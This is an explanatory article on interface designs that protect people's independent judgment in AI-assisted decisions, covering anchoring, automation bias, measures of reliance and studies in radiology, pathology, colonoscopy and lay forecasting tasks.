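# Interface designs that protect independent judgment in AI-assisted decisions

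## Anchoring and overreliance on AI advice, and how they are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's output and makes the final judgment. In some hospitals, for example, software marks or grades an image and a doctor signs the report. People also do this when they consult a chatbot before making a decision. The output often improves the person's judgment, but it can also distort it. Designers have therefore tried interfaces that delay the AI's answer or change its form, so that the person still does some independent thinking.

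Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram in a program that has already analysed it. Next to the image, the program shows a BI-RADS category, a grade on the standard scale radiologists use to describe breast findings and decide what to do next. The correct category is 2, which means benign, but the program shows a 4, which means suspicious and usually leads to a biopsy. Because the radiologist sees the 4 before she examines the image closely, a patch of tissue she might otherwise have passed over looks more suspicious to her.

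The AI's grade of 4 is a *recommendation*, an output that names an answer or action for the case at hand. The radiologist no longer has an *independent judgment*, an assessment that a person forms from the case itself before seeing the AI's output on it. If her own grade drifts upward because she saw the 4 first, that is *anchoring*, in which a value seen early pulls a later judgment toward it, whatever the value's merit. If she skips the close look and enters the 4, that is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking the evidence.

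*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of anchoring to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number draws later estimates toward it. Automation bias can lead people to adopt a wrong output or to miss something because the system failed to flag it. The two concepts overlap, and some researchers treat anchoring as part of automation bias, but the difference matters for design because a person can study the evidence carefully and still be anchored. A reminder to check carefully may therefore correct automation bias without reducing anchoring.

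*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude, since someone may accept an output to save time without trusting it much. The radiologist who enters the AI's incorrect 4 has overrelied, whether because of anchoring or haste. If the 4 had only moved her from a 2 to a 3, she would have been anchored, and wrong, without accepting the recommendation.

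### Good reasons and coincidences

These definitions can count a person as overreliant even when she had good reason to follow the advice. Suppose the radiologist knows that the program grades images of this type correctly nine times in ten, while she manages seven in ten. Nothing in the image settles the matter, so she accepts the program's grade. Her decision counts as overreliance if that grade is wrong but not if it is right, although her reasons are the same in both cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore distinguishes between judging reliance by outcome and judging it by strategy. Judged by outcome, accepting a recommendation is appropriate only if it turns out to be correct. Judged by strategy, accepting it is appropriate whenever the AI's expected performance on the case is better than the person's own. The paper argues against judging by outcome because the result then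 depends on luck.

In experiments, researchers mostly grade decisions by outcome because they know the true answers but seldom know the participants' reasons. A single instance of overreliance is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment.

Grading by outcome also rewards people who follow all advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that users of an accurate system can do well by accepting whatever it suggests, without any discernment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that counted reliance as appropriate when participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% when participants also saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so a participant who followed every recommendation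 without reading it would have scored 75%. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI but not in how well they told good advice from bad, so the increase isn't evidence of better judgment.

A person can also agree with the AI by coincidence. If the radiologist would have graded the image a 4 without help, she and the program made the same mistake independently, but a log of the session looks the same as if she had copied the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues make this objection to simple agreement as a measure of reliance. One remedy is the *switch fraction*, which measures how often people abandon their own first answer for the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) goes further and defines reliance in a way that assumes access to the person's own prior prediction. With that prediction, researchers can also calculate how well the best possible combination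 of person and AI would have done, which matters because the two may err on different cases.

### Weight of advice

For numerical judgments the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first estimates 200, sees an AI estimate of 260 and settles on 230, the weight is 30 divided by 60, or 0.5. Staying at 200 gives 0 and adopting 260 gives 1.

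The formula breaks down when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It also behaves badly close to that point. A person who starts at 258, sees 260 and ends at 264 has barely moved, and gets a weight of 3. Values above 1 arise when people overshoot the advice, and negative ones when they move away from it. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues note, can hide the true size of the effect. Others take absolute distances, or use a normalised version that divides the person's movement by that movement plus the distance still left to the advice. The choice matters, as these results for a first estimate of 200 and advice of 260 show:

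| Final estimate | Signed weight | Absolute weight | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 230 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 260 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 275 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 170 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Someone who recoils from the advice and drops to 170 thus registers, on both unsigned versions, as partly persuaded by it.

Researchers also have to choose how to average the weight that participants give to advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants gave a company's AI a weight of 0.38, averaged within each participant and then across participants. The paper also reports a pooled regression, which gives more influence to rounds in which the first forecast was far from the advice. When participants saw forecasts from two AI systems at once, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35.

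No particular weight is an error in itself. According to a meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite, moving about halfway toward advice is generally sensible if the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, but people on average move only about 30% of the way. A weight of 0.5 could therefore reflect good sense or anchoring, and only comparing how people respond to good and bad advice helps to tell which.

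These measures require a first estimate, and collecting one changes the workflow under study from *AI-first*, in which the user sees the AI's output when starting on the case, to *estimate-first*, in which the user records an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a possible example of this change affecting results. In its first two experiments, participants who could see the inner workings of a model that predicted apartment prices were worse at correcting some of its large errors on odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. In the third, the researchers had about 1,000 new participants price all twelve apartments before seeing the model, so that they could calculate weights of advice. The difference between the groups disappeared.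 The researchers suspect that people who had priced an apartment themselves were more likely to have noticed its strange layout. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is between separate experiments.

In their pilot, participants gave a first estimate for one apartment, saw the model's prediction, and moved on to the next. Those with the simplest transparent model began to make first estimates closer to the predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned the model's rule from earlier cases. These estimates still count as independent under the definition above, because participants made them before seeing the prediction for that apartment. This is a large gap in the definition for people who use the same system every day.

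Researchers can measure the AI's influence without changing an interface that shows its advice first. They can collect people's unaided answers in a separate session weeks earlier, or look for a jump in people's ratings at the score where the AI begins to flag cases. All these methods are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation may contain no single moment of acceptance, and that a user can adopt a chatbot's argument while rejecting the conclusion. They propose tracking influence turn by turn and comparing users' drafts with their final texts.

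### Doctors shown wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

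The drop may not be the same size in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, that it made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the figures don't show how many of the 12 they would have misgraded alone.

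Other experiments in Sánchez's review suggest that the result was not specific to that design. Among cancers that an AI had missed, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI's prompts on screen. This is an error of omission, in which the absence of a mark acts as advice that nothing is wrong. The test set was small and deliberately included many AI errors. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, so some apparent automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. Training does not guarantee protection, since physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained planted errors, though the trial had no untrained comparison group.

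Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system with natural errors. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images unaided, then again at least two weeks later with the AI's prediction on screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that one kind of DNA test requires.

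In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, about 7%, an expert whose first answer was on the correct side of the threshold switched to the wrong side, in agreement with a wrong AI prediction. The rate must be higher among the cases where this error was possible, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong. Experts switched from a wrong classification to a correct one, in agreement with a correct prediction, 29 times, so these switches led to a net loss of correct classifications. The experts' percentage estimates nevertheless improved with AI help. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

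The mean normalised weight of advice was 0.51 overall. It was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. Participants overturned 19 correct answers in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The normalised weight may overstate the AI's influence. It ignores the direction of a change, so it rises above zero whenever an expert's two estimates of a tumour percentage differ, as they would even without AI. No expert read the images twice without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown. Stronger evidence comes from a regression that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The coefficient on the AI's prediction was 0.74 when the prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was farther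 away. The experts discounted bad advice, but on this evidence they were still influenced by it.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI somewhat less, and experience made a larger difference in an experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. When the radiologists used the software, they were told to look at its marks first. Half of the scans contained a false mark, typically on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel. Without AI, the three least experienced readers rated 63.3% of these spots as certainly free of an aneurysm. With the false marks shown, that fell to 23.3%, and their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from 9 to 21. The rate for board-certified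 radiologists fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which could be due to chance, and the rate for senior neuroradiologists stayed at 63.3%.

The gradient is rough because each group had only three readers. It is also hard to reconcile with the mammography result, where even veterans had poor accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a specialist can inspect a marked vessel and recognise a loop, whereas a BI-RADS grade gives the reader less to check. The least experienced readers also had the most to gain from AI, finding every aneurysm with it and 69% without it. Hiding the software altogether would have shielded them from its false marks, but they would have missed those additional aneurysms.

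Two radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, for fear of legal consequences, even if they doubted that an aneurysm was there. No measure of anchoring would detect this pressure.

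## Why an independent human judgment can be worth protecting

An interface that hides an AI's answer, even briefly, withholds information that usually improves decisions. The main argument for hiding it is that a person and an AI can be more accurate together if each judges the case separately. The person often has information that the AI lacks, so some of her errors are unrelated to the AI's. Seeing the AI's answer first makes her errors more like the AI's. If she judges the case alone and then combines the two answers, some of the errors cancel, though there are objections to every step of this argument.

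### Objections to the argument

A radiologist reading a mammogram may know that her patient once had surgery at the spot the program flags as suspicious. The program has only the image, so she is better placed to recognise a scar. On some tasks, though, people seem to have little to add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI's help reached 90%. Presumably each was right about many birds that the other got wrong. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, not far above chance. The AI again scored 73%, but people with its help scored 69%, so the AI was more accurate on its own.

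Even a knowledgeable person may make the same mistakes as the AI. A blurred image is hard for both, and a model that learned from radiologists' grades may have picked up their habits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that when researchers and AI systems collaborate, the AI may contribute little independent information. The overlap in errors will differ from task to task, and a designer can measure it only by collecting answers from both the person and the AI.

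There is good evidence that wrong advice makes people's answers worse. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which erroneous decision support made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. Seeing the AI's answer can also make it impossible to work out what someone would have said alone. If every radiologist moved exactly halfway to the AI's answer, a statistician could calculate their independent answers. But in practice the size of the shift varies, and a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may look less closely at the image and never form a separate judgment.

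Finally, combining the answers helps only if whoever combines them weights them sensibly. This is usually the person who made the first judgment, and people tend to discount advice and to resist revising an answer they have recorded.

### The error of a combined estimate

Suppose a pathologist and an AI each estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many images. The standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size, is h = 10 percentage points for the pathologist and a = 6 for the AI. The final estimate is a weighted average in which w is the weight on the AI:

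final estimate = (1 − w) × pathologist's estimate + w × AI's estimate

The error of the final estimate is the same weighted average of the two errors. Its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

variance = (1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

where r is the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. The last term grows with r because errors in the same direction can't cancel. To find the best weight, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

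−2(1 − w)h² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)rha = 0

Solving for w gives

best w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 100/136, or about 0.74. The variance of the combined estimate is then 0.26² × 100 + 0.74² × 36 ≈ 26.5, so its error is about 5.1. This is lower than the AI's error of 6, even though the pathologist is much less accurate than the AI.

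If the correlation is 0.6, then rha is 36 and the best weight is (100 − 36)/(136 − 72) = 1, so the pathologist's estimate adds nothing. This happens whenever the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 6/10. At higher correlations the formula gives a weight above 1, which would mean moving the combined estimate away from the pathologist's answer.

Now suppose the errors are uncorrelated but the pathologist gives the AI a weight of only 0.3, about the average weight people give to advice. The variance is 0.7² × 100 + 0.3² × 36 = 52.2, and the error is 7.2, which is lower than her own error of 10 but higher than the AI's error of 6.

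| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Error at the best weight | Error at weight 0.5 | Error at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

The lowest achievable error rises from 5.1 to 6.0 as the correlation between the pathologist's errors and the AI's goes from 0 to 0.6, so independence has value. But people who discount advice lose this benefit. Even with uncorrelated errors, the pathologist must give the AI a weight above 0.47 to do better than the AI alone.

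This creates a problem for designers, because a design that anchors the pathologist more strongly can also be more accurate. Suppose that showing the AI's answer first raises the weight the pathologist gives it from 0.3 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The error then falls from 7.2 to 5.8. Double counting also adds little error here. If a colleague mistakes the anchored estimate for an independent one and averages it with the AI's, giving the AI's a weight of 0.74, the AI's total weight becomes 0.87. The error is then 5.4, compared with 5.1 if the pathologist's estimate had been truly independent.

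The figures in the table assume that the AI's estimate gets the same weight on every image. A pathologist who could tell which estimates were wrong could do better than any of these figures by giving those estimates less weight. The accuracy argument for independence is strongest when people can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong but lose that ability if they see the answer first.

### Experiments on people working with AI

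In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The pathologist who gives the AI a weight of 0.3 shows the same pattern. Her error with the AI is 7.2, which is lower than her error of 10 without it but higher than the AI's error of 6.

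The combination of human and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They may be right, but people could produce the same pattern by simply giving the AI's advice less weight than their own judgment. If the pathologist had an error of 6 and the AI an error of 10, a weight of 0.3 on the AI would give a final error of 5.2, lower than either, even if the pathologist couldn't tell good advice from bad.

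The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Few experiments involved creation, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence for or against protecting independent judgment. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and the analysis did not compare people who judged first with people who saw the AI's answer first. The baseline is also demanding, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better on a new task. The average loss may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies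 from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The estimate of that shortfall uses only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign of publication bias.

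AI agents searched for the studies in this analysis, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent from a different developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it checked and 83% of the decisions made after full reading. The analysis may still contain errors, but its results resemble those of 2024 even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

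In the 2026 analysis, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In medicine, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This is some evidence against strict separation, though a hand-off differs from making two independent judgments and combining them later.

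### When the AI is much better than the person

The accuracy argument weakens as AI improves. If the AI's error in the tumour example falls from 6 to 3 while the pathologist's stays at 10, the best weight on the AI is 0.92 and the combined error is 2.9. That is about 4% better than the AI alone, compared with 14% before. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would make the pathologist's estimate worthless. Even with uncorrelated errors, the combined estimate is more accurate than the AI's only if she gives the AI a weight above 0.83. If she moved halfway toward the AI's answer, the error would be 5.2.

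Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions or wrote poor prompts, but they didn't test these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* reports another trial, in which an AI alone scored 90% and clinicians working with it scored 82% or 85%, though these differences could be due to chance.

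Written cases put the doctor at a disadvantage because she and the model get the same text. In a clinic, she can examine the patient and notice that the history in the file is wrong. If she has information that the AI lacks, she can still contribute even when the AI is very accurate. The trials therefore show that doctors add little when they have no extra information, but they can't measure how much doctors add in a clinic.

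### Reasons other than average accuracy

An independent judgment can help people catch rare failures that hardly affect an average. Suppose the AI with an error of 6 also misreads one image in a thousand by 60 points. Its overall error rises only to about 6.3. If the pathologist works alone, the gap between her estimate and the AI's normally has a standard deviation of 11.7, so a hospital could send every image with a gap above 35 to a second reader with few false alarms. That rule would catch the 60-point failure. If she sees the AI's estimate first and moves halfway toward it, the gap is only about 30 and the rule misses the failure.

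This assumes that she would move halfway toward an absurd number, but people do discount advice that looks wrong. She may also override the AI when it is right. If she does so on 1% of the images it reads correctly, she spoils about ten good answers for each failure she catches. That may be worthwhile if the failure would lead to needless surgery and the spoiled answers are slightly off, but not if both errors do similar harm.

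Individual doctors may also be unable to see that a system is failing. Sánchez describes a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall pattern. If they had recorded their own suspicions before seeing the alerts, the hospitals could have compared those suspicions with the model's output.

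Independent judgment can also help doctors account for their decisions. Sánchez explains that under malpractice law, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. He cites an opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with a reason beyond the fact that the system made it. Doctors who have assessed the case themselves have such a reason.

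Some recommendations may not need a separate human judgment. If a doctor has little to add, requiring the doctor's judgment may only ensure that there is someone to blame. There is also little evidence on whether such requirements work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either.

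When many people consult the same AI, they can also lose the variety that makes groups accurate. Suppose 25 pathologists independently estimate the same tumour percentage, each with an error of 10. The error of their average is 10 divided by the square root of 25, or 2. If they each then move halfway toward the same AI estimate, which has an error of 6, each pathologist's own error falls from 10 to 5.8, but the error of the group's average rises from 2 to 3.2. Averaging can't remove the AI's error because it is the same for everyone.

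Real pathologists share training and blind spots, so their errors would overlap even without AI, and the group would have less to lose. The effect also matters only where someone pools the judgments, as a panel or forecasting team does. A patient who sees one doctor benefits from the 5.8. Some evidence suggests a similar trade-off in creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, report that generative AI makes individuals more creative but reduces the diversity of what they produce collectively.

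Finally, people who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. After the introduction, the software was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

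The study was retrospective and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest declines, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the rate before its introduction. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical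 AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, then to 36.3% without it, but their before and after rates did not differ significantly once adjusted for differences between patients.

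The trials measured different things because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Their result is also uncertain. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in that phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a moderate decline.

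Budzyń and colleagues propose studying whether cognitive forcing, a step that makes the user think before accepting an answer, could protect skills. Neither trial tested this. Cognitive forcing would also be hard to add to software that marks polyps on live video, since the doctor has no obvious moment to record her own finding before the mark appears.

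## Recording the user's own estimate before the AI's is shown

Unlike a doctor watching live video, a radiologist reading a stored mammogram can easily record her own finding first, because the program can hold back the AI's grade until she has entered hers. An estimate-first workflow for mammograms could go like this:

1. The program shows the images without any AI output.
2. The radiologist enters a BI-RADS category and rates her confidence in it.
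3. The program locks that entry, so that she can't later change it to match the AI's.
4. The program reveals the AI's category, perhaps with an explanation.
5. She confirms her category or enters a new one, and the program stores both answers.

Locking the radiologist's first answer preserves a record of it, but she can still change her mind, and her second answer is the one that goes into the report. With both answers stored, the hospital can see how often she disagreed with the AI, how often she changed her answer to match it, and, once biopsy results arrive, whether she was right to change it.

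Researchers often use this sequence, known as the judge-advisor system, to measure how much people rely on advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a version in which participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction, rate their confidence from 1 to 7, read the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predict again. Testing whether answering first helps also requires a comparison group who see the AI's output from the start.

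Estimate-first also differs from asking people to think first. If the program displays its 4 next to a reminder to form an independent view, the radiologist has already seen the 4, and nobody can tell whether she followed the reminder. Hiding the 4 for thirty seconds is better, but she may spend the time answering email. Even if she studies the images, she may have only a vague impression when the 4 appears, and she could then believe she had been leaning toward a 4 all along. Entering a category first makes her settle on one, and the record keeps her from misremembering it.

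A user can still defeat the design by entering an arbitrary estimate. Suppose a pathologist has to estimate the percentage of tumour cells before the program will show the AI's figure, and she enters 50 for every image to save time. When the AI's 20 appears, she has no judgment of her own to compare it with, so a wrong figure can mislead her as easily as in an AI-first workflow. If she accepts the 20, the log will show a weight of advice of 1, as if she had abandoned a considered estimate. The hospital also can't use the gap between her first answer and the AI's to detect an AI failure, because the gap depends only on how far the AI's figure is from 50.

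Pre-filled fields make careless answers easier to give and harder to spot. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists rate the likelihood of each possible finding on a slider that started at 0%. About three-quarters of the ratings stayed there. Most of the findings were absent, so many of these ratings may have been deliberate, but the researchers couldn't tell a deliberate 0% from an untouched slider. An empty field would avoid that ambiguity. A hospital could also look for repetitive entries, or compare the accuracy of first answers with that of readings where no AI answer is shown afterward. If the first answers are much less accurate, people are probably not trying.

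### Tests with lay participants

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran an early test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one setting, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 participants estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 real cases, giving estimates in steps of 10 percentage points.

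Some participants worked without AI, and some saw a statistical model's estimate next to the case. The estimate-first group recorded an estimate, saw the model's, and then answered again. Three more groups tried other ways of presenting the model. Each estimate earned a score of

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30% for a borrower who repaid the loan scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The average scores were:

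| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Estimate-first, first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Estimate-first, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The estimate-first group gave the best final answers of any participant group in both settings. Its advantage over the AI-first group was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations for pretrial release and 0.05 for loans.

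Surprisingly, about 70% of the estimate-first group's advantage over people without AI in the pretrial setting, and 75% in the loan setting, existed before participants saw the model's estimate for the case (second row of the table). Green and Chen suggest that participants had learned what a sensible estimate looks like from the model's estimates in earlier cases. Similarly, in the pilot on apartment prices, people's first estimates drifted toward predictions they had not yet seen. The early advantage also shows that participants weren't entering throwaway answers, at least on average.

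The model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely was enough to raise their scores. Average scores were higher in designs where participants matched the model's figure more often. How far estimate-first participants moved toward the model's estimate was not significantly related to the model's accuracy on that case, so their higher scores are not evidence that they were better at spotting bad advice.

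Estimate-first seemed to reduce a racial disparity. With the AI-first display, participants' estimates were 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, relative to the model's estimates. In the estimate-first group, the difference was 0.6 points. Green and Chen also measured how strongly the model pulled people's estimates upward. The weight on the model was 0.38 higher for black defendants in the AI-first group, but only 0.07 higher in the estimate-first group. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured the pull from different starting points. For the estimate-first group, they used each participant's own first answer, which may already have contained some bias. For the AI-first group, they used the average answer of people without AI.

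The order could have a larger effect than these results suggest, because some participants reported trying not to look at the model's estimate until they had reached their own conclusion. Any who did this in the AI-first group were choosing to form their own estimate first. However, Fogliato and colleagues mention a similar 2021 experiment in which researchers detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two orders.

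*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared estimate-first with other kinds of cognitive forcing. Its 199 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which was low in carbohydrates.

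Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestions immediately, with figures for the carbohydrates each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. In one version they also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs presented the same suggestions and explanations later. In the estimate-first design, participants answered alone and could then revise. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. Each participant tried two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each, three of them with a wrong suggestion. The results for the main ingredient were:

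| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw the wrong suggestion still did far better. The benefit was smaller on the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Correct answers on that task when the AI was wrong rose from 3% to 9%, and overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

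Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. If it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably hurt a little when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the scores in the table imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 5/(19 + 5), or about 21%, of the time. This threshold is rough because it rests on small differences between rounded averages, and people may treat a more reliable AI differently. But the same step could plausibly help users of a mediocre system and harm users of a very good one.

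The forcing figures pool the three designs, so they don't show how well estimate-first works by itself. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but only about 44 people on average used each design, and each saw just three wrong suggestions with it, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but chance could explain both of these differences. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The researchers take this as evidence of a trade-off between acceptability and performance. It may also mean that trusting people follow an AI more, whatever the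 interface.

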